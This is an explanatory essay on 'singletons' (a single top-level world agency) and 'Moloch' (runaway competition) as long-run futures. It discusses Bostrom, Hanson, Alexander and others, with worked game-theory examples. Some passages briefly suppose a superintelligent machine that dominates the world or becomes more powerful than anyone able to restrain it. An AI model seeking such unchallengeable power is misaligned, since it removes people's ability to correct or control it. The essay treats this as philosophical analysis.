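# Singletons and Molochs: concentrated control and unchecked competition as long-run futures

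## Background: coordination problems, selection and the long-run future

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. "Moloch" is a nickname for competition that pushes everyone towards an outcome almost nobody would choose. Both terms come up in a small literature, mostly by philosophers and economists, on how civilisation might develop over thousands or millions of years. They represent opposite dangers: a singleton could fix one set of values in place for a very long time, while unchecked competition could gradually eliminate whatever does not help its holders compete. Much of the debate is about whether people can avoid one danger without causing the other.

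### The rise of farming

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) illustrates the danger of competition with the replacement of hunting and gathering by agriculture. Farming yields more food than foraging on the same land, so farming societies could support larger populations. When growing populations brought the two groups into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone lived by agriculture.

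Farmers were better than foragers at taking and holding territory, but early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease. The popular historian Jared Diamond called the move to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it. Stone Age people could not coordinate across the globe, and if they could have, most would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life.

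Assadi treats competition between communities as a plausible reading of the evidence, not an established one. The health comparison concerns early farmers and does not show whether their distant descendants were better off. If the reading is right, a practice can spread across almost the whole world because the groups that adopt it displace the groups that don't, whether or not it improves anyone's life. The spread still depended on contact. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea.

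### Coordination problems

Two mechanisms are at work in the farming story, and one of them operates through people's choices. Economists study it with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game named after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to inform on the other. In an invented example, two neighbouring peoples must each decide whether to forage or farm. Foraging gives a better diet, while farming gives a larger population and therefore more land. The first figure in each cell is the payoff to people A, and the second is the payoff to people B.

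| | B forages | B farms |
|---|---|---|
| A forages | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A farms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B forages, A gets 3 by foraging and 4 by farming. If B farms, A gets 0 by foraging and 1 by farming. So A does better by farming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore farm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by foraging. This happens even though neither has misunderstood anything or wished the other harm. A mutual promise to keep foraging would not help by itself, since each would still gain by breaking it. A penalty on farming would help if it were larger than 1 and applied reliably to both, because each would then do better by foraging whatever the other did. Repeated dealings may also help, if each side can punish a breach in later rounds.

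The rule behind the table also applies to larger groups. Each people starts with 3. Taking up farming gives a people 4 and takes 3 from every people in the region, including itself. With *n* peoples, each still gains 4 − 3 = 1 by switching, whatever the others do. Once all have switched, each is left with 3 + 4 − 3*n*, which is 1 for two peoples and −2 for three. More generally, if an act gives its doer a benefit *b* and takes *c* from each member of the group, everyone has reason to do it when *b* > *c*, and everyone is worse off if all do it when *nc* > *b*. Assadi describes such collective action problems in similar terms: one actor gets the benefit of an act while a group bears at least part of the burden, so selfish actors do more of it than is good for them all.

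Game theorists often reserve "coordination problem" for situations where everybody wants to make the same choice and nobody is tempted to cheat, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Writers on the long-run future use the phrase more broadly, and their central case is the prisoner's dilemma.

### Selection

The second mechanism is selection, which occurs wherever the members of a population differ, pass on their differences, and grow in number at unequal rates. It does not require anyone to decide anything. Traits can also spread without genes, as when a firm copies a rival's methods or a conqueror imposes his laws on a province. A type's fitness is the rate at which it grows or is copied relative to its rivals. Given time, a small difference in fitness is enough for one type to become almost the whole population. If a type that starts as 1 per cent of the population grows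 by 2 per cent a generation while its only rival grows by 1 per cent, it makes up half the population after about 470 generations and 99 per cent after about 930.

In that example the slower type keeps growing, but its share of the whole shrinks. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes this relative decline from absolute decline, in which a type's possessions dwindle until it dies out. Which one occurs depends largely on whether the faster type can take what the slower type holds. The slower type would keep a small share if enforcement of property rights were near-perfect, but otherwise it may end up with nothing.

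Both mechanisms contributed to the spread of farming. Hunter-gatherers who saw their neighbours' numbers and took up agriculture were responding to incentives, much as in the table. Others died without changing their ways, and selection removed them from the population. The two mechanisms limit persuasion in different ways. The players in a prisoner's dilemma already know that the outcome is bad for them, so telling them changes nothing. Under selection, a group may be persuaded and act accordingly, but if doing so slows its growth, later generations will contain fewer people like them.

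How far selection governs events depends on the scale at which anyone coordinates. The economist Robin Hanson (2008) observes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that genes can coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but that on larger scales they compete for scarce resources with little coordination. Biologists can therefore reason from selection and hard physical limits.

### Existential risk and artificial general intelligence

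The literature uses a definition from Bostrom's 2002 paper to describe what would be lost if either danger came about. He sorts risks by how many people they reach and how badly they affect each one. An existential risk is global in reach and terminal in effect, meaning that its bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half matters most here, since neither a bad singleton nor runaway competition need kill everyone. Bostrom's list of cases covers both. It includes an intolerant world government that realises only a small part of the good an advanced civilisation could contain, and the slow erosion of people's core values by evolution, which he files under "whimpers".

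Permanence is central to this definition. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) adds that a global tyranny nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster if it were horrible enough, even if the human species survived. Conversely, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without an existential disaster if new forms of intelligent life carried on what people had valued.

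"Potential" is harder to define, because judging that a future wastes it requires some view of what is worth having, as Bostrom acknowledges. A future can also qualify as a catastrophe without being bad on the whole. Assadi points out that it need only fall dramatically short of what would ideally have been possible, so a world full of fairly contented people might count. Some readers will find that a strange use of "catastrophe", but the definition has remained in use. The review article *Extinction of the Human Species* gives a close variant, under which irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias count alongside extinction.

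Artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes up in discussions of both futures. Assadi defines it as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than people can. Other definitions exist. This one leaves aside whether such a system would be conscious or would think as people do. Because software can be copied and modified, a population of AGI systems might evolve quickly under competition. But these systems need not age or die, and an operator might reset one whose goals had drifted, so AGI might also keep a set of values fixed long after the people who chose them were gone.

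### What it means to call a future an attractor

In the loose sense used for long-run history, an attractor is a state that many paths lead into and few lead out of. These two properties need separate evidence.

Extinction is permanent, but we cannot infer from this alone how likely it is. Bostrom's 2009 paper describes a contrasting case, a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and rebuilds. Many kinds of disaster might start such a cycle, but each round carries some chance of ending it, through either extinction or a civilisation that lasts. Over a long enough time the cycle almost certainly ends, unless the chance of it ending in each round falls towards zero fast enough.

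The arithmetic behind that condition applies to any supposedly permanent state. If the chance of leaving the state in any given century is a constant *p*, the chance of still being in it after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after ten thousand years and roughly one in 23,000 after a hundred thousand. If *p* instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of never leaving is about 98 per cent. A regime that looks very secure in any one century may therefore be nowhere near permanent unless its remaining weaknesses keep shrinking.

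In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because political organisation has long been growing in scale, from bands to nation states and beyond. He is less confident that it would last, writing only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. The historical trend is little evidence for such permanence. Assadi notes that a world government could last a million years before breaking up into competing states, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time in which the Earth can support life.

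There is little doubt about how the world could enter a competitive future, because it already has many independent powers and no single state has ever ruled all of it. The open questions are where competition leads and whether the result would last. Farming spread almost everywhere, but that equilibrium ended when the industrial revolution transformed farming societies. Assadi suggests that a set of advantageous practices could persist indefinitely if technology stopped advancing. He also describes a second route to a lasting outcome, in which competition changes what the actors themselves want. Someone might later end the competition and choose a future deliberately, but the choice would reflect values that competition had already changed, so competition could have permanent effects without being permanent itself.

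The share of the long-run future spent under a singleton depends on how likely singletons are to break up, as well as how likely they are to form. Suppose the world is always either competitive or under a singleton, so that leaving one state means entering the other. Suppose also, with figures again invented, that a competitive world has a 1 per cent chance per century of turning into a singleton. If singletons never break up, the world eventually comes under one and stays there, however slow the process. If a singleton has a 2 per cent chance per century of breaking up, the world spends about a third of its time under singletons in the long run.

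### Where the ideas come from

Work on unchecked competition came before work on concentrated control. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how selection eventually determines the behaviour of colonists at the frontier of space settlement. The result assumes there are no enforceable property rights in unsettled places, as Hanson made clear when he announced the paper that March.

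Bostrom introduced the singleton as a possible answer to this kind of problem. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, he outlines how evolution might eliminate activities that people value but that bring no competitive advantage. He concludes that the only way to prevent this may be a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which he calls a singleton. He developed the evolutionary worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which discusses dystopian scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation. His 2006 note, based on informal remarks from 2002, discusses the singleton separately.

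In 2014 the essayist Scott Alexander gave the competitive trap its popular name, Moloch, which he took from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Assadi credits the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe with the term "value erosion" for the existential risk that competitive pressure might pose. Assadi's own term, "evolutionary future", comes from a paper dated June 2023 on PhilArchive and means a future that competition steers in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Unlike "value erosion", the term doesn't imply a loss of value, so one can consistently expect an evolutionary future and doubt that it would be a catastrophe.

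## What a singleton is

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom borrowed the word for a world order with a single agency at the top that has two powers. The first is the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence or supremacy. The second is effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. We will call these powers "security" and "control".

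An agency can have control or security without having both. A world empire that set every tax and border would lack security if its own generals might overthrow it next year, and an indestructible machine that could only defend itself would lack control. Both powers are abilities, so an agency that could raise taxes everywhere but chooses not to still has control. Security does not guarantee permanence, since a singleton could hold off every threat of its own time and still fall to a later one.

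### Forms it could take

Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no one could threaten it or thwart its plans. Another is the "transcending upload", a biological mind that moves onto a computer, is enhanced until it is superintelligent, and comes to dominate the world.

Two other examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. The content of the values matters, because nations that all believed their own people should have the best land would share a value and still fight over the land. More precisely, Assadi says that there is strictly no collective action problem when what benefits each member is also what benefits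 the group. Even then, he notes, people with a common goal may have trouble sharing information or overseeing joint work.

Bostrom's other example of a singleton without a ruler is a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough agents follow the code and can recognise other followers, joining may be in others' interest too. As an invented example, suppose that obeying the code lowers each follower's welfare by 3 units, and that favour from other followers raises it by 10*x* units, where *x* is their share of the population. Agents gain from joining when 10*x* > 3, so the code spreads by itself once more than 30 per cent follow it. Below that share, followers do better by leaving, so the code needs some other support to reach the threshold.

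If outsiders can pass as followers half the time, they collect half the benefit at no cost, so joining adds only 5*x* and the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If they can pass four times in five, joining adds at most 2, which never covers the cost. Bostrom therefore requires that monitoring and enforcement be feasible in the example. He also requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A universal ban on theft would not be enough, because states could all obey it and still run an arms race.

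### What a singleton need not be

A singleton can contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide how it acts. It can also contain competition. Assadi distinguishes competition set up for a purpose, such as rivalry between firms or political parties, from competition that emerges from uncoordinated action. A world republic could hold fierce elections, provided the losing party could not break up the republic.

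A singleton also doesn't have to be intrusive. Bostrom imagines a machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, because it enforced only a few background conditions such as basic security. He warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid as a large bureaucracy, or as prone to micromanaging. In a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Sebastian_Hagen separates holding ultimate power from how much of it the holder uses. That seems right as a matter of definition, though people who know that an agency could overrule them may behave differently even if it never does.

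A singleton is not necessarily good, either. Bostrom allows for good, bad and neutral singletons, and the wiki entry *Singleton*, by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, includes the extreme case of one that destroys the civilisation it has just taken over.

The definition is stricter about outside rivals. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach, because these could threaten its supremacy and there would no longer be one agency at the top. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton without any change on Earth, if a colony on Mars declared independence and kept it. Assadi avoids part of this difficulty by using "world" for the whole of human civilisation, including any parts of it in space, but alien neighbours would still be a problem. Bostrom accepts that many singletons could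 coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

### What it could solve and what it would risk

According to Bostrom, all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. He lists four that may have no solution in a world with many independent agencies at the top:

- Arms races could end in enormous destruction or extinction, and they are costly even if no war follows.
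- A race to colonise space could burn up resources that everyone might have shared, as Hanson's model predicts for a world without a singleton.
- A state, an elite group or one person could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to appropriate vast resources.
- Evolution could lead to a dystopia, since nothing ensures that its pressures push in desirable directions.

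A singleton could deal with the evolutionary problem by changing which traits bring growth. In the earlier example of two types growing at 2 and 1 per cent a generation, a charge that cut the faster type's growth by one percentage point would keep their shares constant.

The technological lead is a slightly odd item on the list, because whoever gained it might become a singleton. Bostrom answers that a singleton formed beforehand could have distributed the benefits more equally. That depends on the singleton's character as well as its power. Solving the other three problems also depends on both, since a dictator able to end an evolutionary decline might not want to.

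The main drawback he admits is that a singleton could turn out bad. A bad state harms only part of civilisation, and other societies can limit the damage. Better-run rivals may overtake or invade a stagnant state, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and flourishing neighbours may inspire reform. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. A good singleton might maintain a range of different societies as a precaution, but this would help more against slow stagnation than against a singleton that had already turned bad and could abolish the arrangement.

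Bostrom also says that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, and he leaves open whether the resulting inefficiency would outweigh the gains from coordination. He warns that creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while others still had significant power, but that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

### The wide and narrow senses

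The word "singleton" has a narrow and a wide sense. Bostrom's two powers suggest that somebody holds them, so in the narrow sense a singleton is one government, group or machine with supreme power. His "essential property" does not suggest a holder, so in the wide sense a singleton is any arrangement that solves global coordination problems, including a shared moral code.

Bostrom means the wide sense. He says the concept is much broader and more abstract than that of a world government, which is only one type of singleton. An Effective Altruism Forum entry created by Pablo follows him, requiring only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". *Superintelligence 8*, a later post for the same reading group, defines a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents, which fits either sense. Other writers tend towards the narrow sense, and some depart further from Bostrom.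 Zweibelson (2023), who directs a strategy group at US Space Command, warns of a catastrophic war between those with a functioning AI singleton and those trying to develop one. If the rivals in such a war had a real chance of winning, their opponent would not yet be a singleton in Bostrom's terms.

Work on international relations covers a similar range. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) use "world system of governance" to mean institutions that greatly ease cooperation, resolve conflicts with recognised authority and significantly reduce the risk of war between states. Proposals for such a system range from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralised world state with a monopoly on force. Only those at the centralised end would create a singleton in the narrow sense.

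Worlds with a single ruler count in both senses, so the test of the distinction is in cases where power is divided or incomplete.

### Hard cases

A hegemon, a state richer and stronger than any other, is not secure if its rivals have nuclear weapons, because they could devastate it. Its control also stops at their borders. Wealth does not necessarily change this. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 per cent of world output might have significant leverage over one with 95 per cent. The online essay *On the rationality of deterring ASI* argues that sole control of superintelligence might bring a monopoly of world power. Such a monopoly would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, in which each side can answer an attack with a ruinous one, and the essay calls that "a high bar".

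The United States had no nuclear-armed rival between 1945 and 1949. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, says human considerations kept it from using this advantage to create a singleton. Commenters under KatjaGrace's post disagreed about whether it could have done so. JoshuaFox thought early strikes on Soviet cities might have brought world domination. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The answer affects how close the United States was to security. Even if it could have won control in a war, it did not yet have control, so at most it had an opportunity to form a singleton.

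The United Nations has neither power. Assadi observes that global institutions generally cannot use force against states that defy them and must rely on weaker inducements, such as aid or access to markets. If they could enforce their decisions directly, he says, they would have become a world government. The UN helps states coordinate on some matters, but it has not ended arms races, so it is not a singleton in the wide sense either.

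A confederation is harder to classify. Assadi asks whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or many. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a body that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate violence in its territory, where others may use force only as far as it permits. Assadi cannot tell whether the early United States met this test, and a worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt. Congress had some control over territory, since it organised the western lands, but it could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money. Its security would have been doubtful if several states had turned against it. A worldwide version would therefore fail the narrow test, but it could pass the wide one if its members reliably acted together on global problems.

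Some designs deliberately divide power. Jebari and Adler describe political theorist Daniel Deudney's proposal for a global institution that would restrain nuclear and other weapons by requiring several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use them. It might provide much of the benefit of security without concentrating power, and it would give nobody general control over taxes or territory.

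Suppose two powers divide the world between them and build machines to enforce a treaty. Assadi calls such machines "treaty bots", an idea he credits to Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes a digital inspector that could examine private computers, report any crime and discard its memories of everything else. Its source code might be open so that all parties could check how it worked. If neither power can subvert the machines, the arrangement as a whole has security, but its control extends only as far as the treaty. An agreement limited to weapons would leave the two free to compete in trade or population, while one that also covered taxes, territory and growth might solve enough problems to make the pair a singleton in the wide sense. If the two powers can amend the treaty by agreement, the arrangement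 is not a singleton in the narrow sense, because there are still two agencies at the top. If they have given up that ability, the machines may be the highest authority, but they count as a singleton only if the treaty gives them broad control.

Finally, a world of isolated territories that nobody can conquer is not a singleton in either sense, because each government has security and control at home but no agency has either over the world. Assadi points out that a strong enough defensive advantage removes the need for collective action, because each territory can ignore its competitors. That could prevent an evolutionary future, but the world would still be unable to solve global coordination problems. If the territories were too far apart to affect one another at all, each could be a singleton in its own region under Bostrom's allowance for distant singletons.

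| Case | Security | Control | Narrow sense | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemon with nuclear-armed rivals | No | Stops at rivals' borders | No | No |
| United Nations | No | No | No | No |
| Worldwide confederation | Doubtful | Partial | No | If members reliably cooperate |
| Two powers under a machine-enforced treaty | If neither can subvert the machines | Over what the treaty covers | Only if the machines have the last word and broad control | If the treaty covers the main global problems |
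| Isolated, unconquerable territories | Local only | Local only | No | No |

The confederation, the treaty, and Bostrom's examples of a moral code and convergence on shared values are singletons in the wide sense but not in the narrow one. Because the wide sense includes these cases, it makes the claim that a singleton is the only alternative to runaway competition much easier to defend.

### A matter of degree

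Being a singleton may be a matter of degree, given the many partial answers in the table. Even a single human mind is imperfectly coordinated, and no future civilisation is likely to do better in every respect. But there are two problems with defining a singleton as the opposite of Moloch, so that a future is more of a singleton the less it drifts towards outcomes nobody wants. First, the isolated territories might avoid all such drift, and would then count as a perfect singleton despite having no common agency. Second, the definition would make it true by definition that a singleton prevents Moloch, when whether it does is one of the things people want to find out.

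Another version measures how close the world is to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the earlier table of foragers and farmers, the outcome where both farm is off the frontier, since both would gain if both foraged. But the outcome where one farms and takes the other's land is on it, because any change would leave the winner worse off. So the measure cannot distinguish cooperation from successful exploitation. It would also give a low score to an incompetent world dictatorship, however secure its power.

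It seems better to grade security and control separately, and to say which matters an agency controls. Diegocaleiro, another commenter under KatjaGrace's post, partly does this by suggesting that a singleton might be able to check evolutionary selection and do nothing else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that such a singleton would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would mean. His doubt about the meaning has some merit, because selection can work through births, trade, war and the copying of software. An agency able to check all of it would probably need a good deal of control over everything else.

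### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. This is a prediction, so one can accept it while dreading the result. Bostrom thinks it is more likely true than not, though he calls the question open and gives no probability. He cites the historical trend towards larger political units, as well as technologies that might give one power a decisive lead. But he acknowledges that wider use of cryptography could make centrally controlled singletons harder to form.

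The hypothesis has no deadline, so another thousand years of independent states would not refute it. It would be false if civilisation went extinct before a singleton formed, or if it spread through space as independent powers that stayed within reach of one another and never united.

The likelihood of the singleton hypothesis depends on what counts as a singleton. Someone might give a 35 per cent chance to a world government, ruling group or machine, and a further 20 per cent to coordination without a supreme ruler. That person would agree with Bostrom that a singleton is more likely than not, at 55 per cent, while expecting that no single power will ever rule the world. Jebari and Adler argue that humanity, if it survives, will probably come under a world system of governance, and they give reasons to expect one within a few centuries, but they take no position on which kind. A system that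 made war much rarer would meet part of their definition even if it could not stop a determined member from leaving, so their forecast could come true without a singleton in the narrow sense.

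## What Moloch is

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asks how a system can keep going when everyone in it hates it. In Ginsberg's poem the answer is Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. Alexander uses the name figuratively, because picturing a society as a single agent makes it obvious how little the society behaves like one.

Most of the essay's fourteen examples share a general form. Competitors each try to get as much as they can of some X, such as profit, votes, territory or offspring. A chance comes up to get more X by giving up something else they value. Those who take it pull ahead, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off. The process then repeats with the next value that can be traded for X, and stops only when no such values are left. For example,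 a clothing manufacturer may want to pay his workers more, but if his rivals don't do the same, he has to charge more than they do and goes bankrupt.

Competition does not always require a sacrifice, hence the words "can trade". *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, a forum post, plots humanity's values against competitiveness. A society well inside the limit of what is possible can gain more of both at once, and more of one means less of the other only at the limit. A commenter objected that the model does not show which way a society will move once it reaches the limit. A drift towards competitiveness needs a separate explanation, such as selfishness being more common than altruism, or rivals displacing anyone who holds back.

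### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's most precise example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), his repost of a piece he wrote about five years earlier. A thousand companies each own one fish farm on a lake, and in clean water each farm would make $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. If all thousand pollute, none of them makes any money. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each makes $700.

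Then Steve, one of the farmers, switches his filter off. He makes $999 and everyone else makes $699, so others copy him. If *k* farms are polluting, each polluter makes 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter makes 700 − *k*.

| Farms polluting | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
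| 700 | $300 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

The rows for 300 and 700 polluters are additions, and the others match Alexander's figures. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters make less than they did when everyone filtered. They still have no reason to switch back, because whatever the others do, a farm that turns off its filter saves $300 and loses $1 to its own waste, a gain of $299 (Alexander rounds it to $300). Each time a farm turns off its filter, the farms together lose $700, the $1,000 of damage minus the $300 saved.

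More generally, let there be *n* farms, and let a filter cost its owner *c* and be worth *b* to each farm on the lake. An owner who installs one gains *b* and pays *c*, so a selfish owner will not bother if *b* < *c*. If all *n* owners install filters, each gains *nb* and pays *c*, so all of them are better off if *c* < *nb*. The trap exists when both are true:

*b* < *c* < *nb*

In Alexander's lake, this condition is 1 < 300 < 1,000. It is the same as in the earlier farming example but with *b* and *c* swapped, because a filter costs its owner and helps everyone.

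The formula also shows what would end the trap. If a filter cost less than $1 a month, every farm would run one voluntarily. On a lake with fewer than 300 farms, filters would cost more than the damage they prevented, so the farmers would be better off polluting. If one company bought 301 farms, it would run filters on all of them even if nobody else did, because each filter would save it $301.

In Alexander's story, the farmers then try a voluntary Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who makes $999 while the signatories make $699, and the pact unravels. Dividing the lake into private plots also fails, because waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. However, the political economist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that managed shared resources without a central ruler.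 Alexander's real-world example is the collapse of Canada's Northern cod fishery, where no fisherman wanted to catch less while competitors caught the fish he left. He thinks strict government quotas would have saved it.

### Four kinds of trap

"Moloch" covers at least four processes, which differ in what they destroy and whether people could later undo the damage.

| Process | Alexander's example | What is lost | Could a later agreement undo it? |
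|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma among fixed agents | Fish farms | Income, or a shared resource | Yes, if the resource can recover |
| Race for relative position | Arms races | Effort that cancels out | It can stop the waste but not recover it |
| Malthusian squeeze | Rats filling an island | Everything above subsistence | Yes, if numbers fall or resources grow faster |
| Selection | Art-loving rats dying out | A value, or those who held it | Perhaps not, as nobody may be left who wants to |

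In a dilemma among fixed agents, the same people with the same wishes remain at the end. The farmers on the ruined lake would still prefer $700 to nothing and would still accept an enforceable pact. Whether the loss is permanent therefore depends on whether the physical damage can be undone. A lake may clear within a few years, but an overfished stock may never recover.

In a race for position, competitors want something that cannot increase for everyone, such as rank. Alexander describes a theory that American families compete in this way for houses in good school districts. If every family takes a second job to bid more, each ends up in the same house as before, with less time for its children. Arms races can work similarly. Suppose two rival states each spend 10 per cent of their output on weapons, and their security depends only on the ratio between their forces. If both halved their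 military budgets, each would be just as secure and would have another 5 per cent of its output to spend on other things. They could agree to do this at any time, unless the race had already led to a war that destroyed them both.

The Malthusian squeeze comes from population growth. Alexander imagines rats arriving on an island with plenty of food, where they eat, lounge about and compose works of art. If the colony began with a single pair, and every rat paired off and raised a dozen young with its mate, the fifth generation would number more than 15,000. The island can support only 10,000. Deaths rise until they match births, and the spare food and leisure disappear. The rats' tastes don't have to change for this to happen, so a lasting fall in the birth rate could bring the leisure back. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to the essay, the blogger Artir points out that humanity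 escaped the squeeze without any agreement. Innovation accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and fertility in advanced economies later fell below two children per woman.

Alexander then adds a sect of rats that gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, so the sect gradually replaces the other rats, and eventually no rat composes anything. As Artir notes, this goes beyond Malthus, who argued only that population grows until births equal deaths. The loss of art is also harder to reverse, because the surviving rats descend from those that did not care about it. A larger food supply would give them more leisure but no reason to spend it composing, and none of them would want an agreement to bring art back.

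Alexander also discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they began as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. On those assumptions they would reach about 57 per cent. But they also acknowledged that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults, though they expected to do better. At that rate only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would stay, and the movement would shrink without converts.

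### What has held the traps back

Alexander also asks why people are not already living at subsistence, with everything else traded away. He gives four reasons.

Spare resources are one thing that can hold off this competition. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, until their numbers catch up. Scott Alexander thinks humanity is in a similar period, which Robin Hanson calls the "dream time", when people can spend effort on art and philosophy without rivals displacing them.

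Physical limits also give people some protection. A slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would get less work out of them, so the most profitable treatment is not the most cruel. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that the brutal slavery of the American South was probably inefficient. Artir replies, following the economic historian Robert Fogel, that it was efficient. If so, physical limits protect people less than Alexander supposed. Artir still finds some hope in the history of slavery, since people can abolish a practice because they think it is wrong, even when it is profitable.

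Competitors also often need to please people to win. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to sell to Americans and hire Ethiopians, so it cannot let its coffee or its working conditions become too bad. Politicians similarly need votes. But this protects only the people a competitor needs, and only from harms they know about. The plantation might use a pesticide that secretly poisons its customers, or build over the burial ground of a tribe that supplies neither workers nor buyers. Artir answers that laboratories may detect the poison and courts may punish the growers, but he admits suing poor farmers in another country is difficult.

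The last check is coordination, which Alexander divides into agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments provide both, and so do schools that punish cheating and students who shun cheaters. But the people in these institutions are competing too. An official who tries to end corporate subsidies may lose corporate donations, and then lose office to someone who promises to keep the subsidies.

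Alexander expects technology to weaken all four checks. Stimulants and GPS trackers would let a slave owner demand more work, and a robot would need no rest. People can have only one pregnancy every nine months and must then raise the child, but a mind that ran on a computer could be copied as fast as the hardware allowed. Suppose, for illustration, that there were enough resources for a thousand times the current population. The population would take almost 700 years to reach that limit if it grew by 1 per cent a year, but only ten months if it doubled every month.

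If machines did all work better and more cheaply than humans, employers would also no longer need human workers. People without wages would have little to spend, so firms would not need them as customers either. Better propaganda could let politicians win votes without serving voters. Alexander is more divided about coordination. The internet helps people organise, but he worries about markets that no authority can trace or shut down, and about a superintelligence with more power than everyone who might try to restrain it.

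His case is strongest on spare resources and the need to please people, because both depend on human traits that machines might not share. It is weaker on coordination, since technology could also make agreements much easier to monitor, as the treaty machines discussed earlier would. Artir thinks the law could stop copied minds from violating other people's rights, as it restrains people now. That would require an authority strong enough to enforce the law against the minds or their owners.

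### Would a little kindness be enough?

Artir mainly objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and argues that assuming 95 per cent instead would mostly solve the problem. We can test this with the fish farm example.

Suppose it means that each owner values a dollar earned by any other farm at 5 cents. A $300 filter would then be worth $1 plus 999 times 5 cents, or about $51, to the owner buying it. The owner would have to value the other farms' dollars at about 30 cents for the filter to be worthwhile. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of owners run filters out of conscience and the rest don't. Those 50 farms each lose $250 a month, while the 950 polluters each make $50. The conscientious owners go out of business first, so competition selects against them.

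Besides generosity, Artir cites research in which real prisoners often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and he points out that most dealings in life are repeated. People who care slightly about each other can also set up rules that change everyone's incentives. For the lake, he proposes a contract that requires every farm to run a filter. It takes effect only if all thousand owners sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. An owner who refuses to sign stays at $0, because the contract fails, while an owner who signs can expect $700. Cheating afterwards gains an owner $299, so a reliable fine larger than that would prevent it.

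The unanimity rule removes the problem of Mike, but it gives every owner a veto. Artir considers an owner who demands a payment *P* from each of the others before signing. That owner would make $700 + 999*P*, and the others would make $700 − *P* each. Total profit would still be $700,000, but the holdout could push *P* close to $700 and take nearly all of it. If several owners tried this, the deal might collapse. Artir would let the courts decide whether the holdout had any right to pollute.

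Artir's solution, like Alexander's, needs somebody who can punish a farm for polluting, but the two writers disagree about how much power that requires. Artir distinguishes government, which is broad and hard to challenge, from governance, which can be limited to one problem and come from many sources. Limited governance is a reasonable answer for a lake inside a country with working courts, but it doesn't carry over easily to an arms race, because no court can reliably fine a nuclear-armed state.

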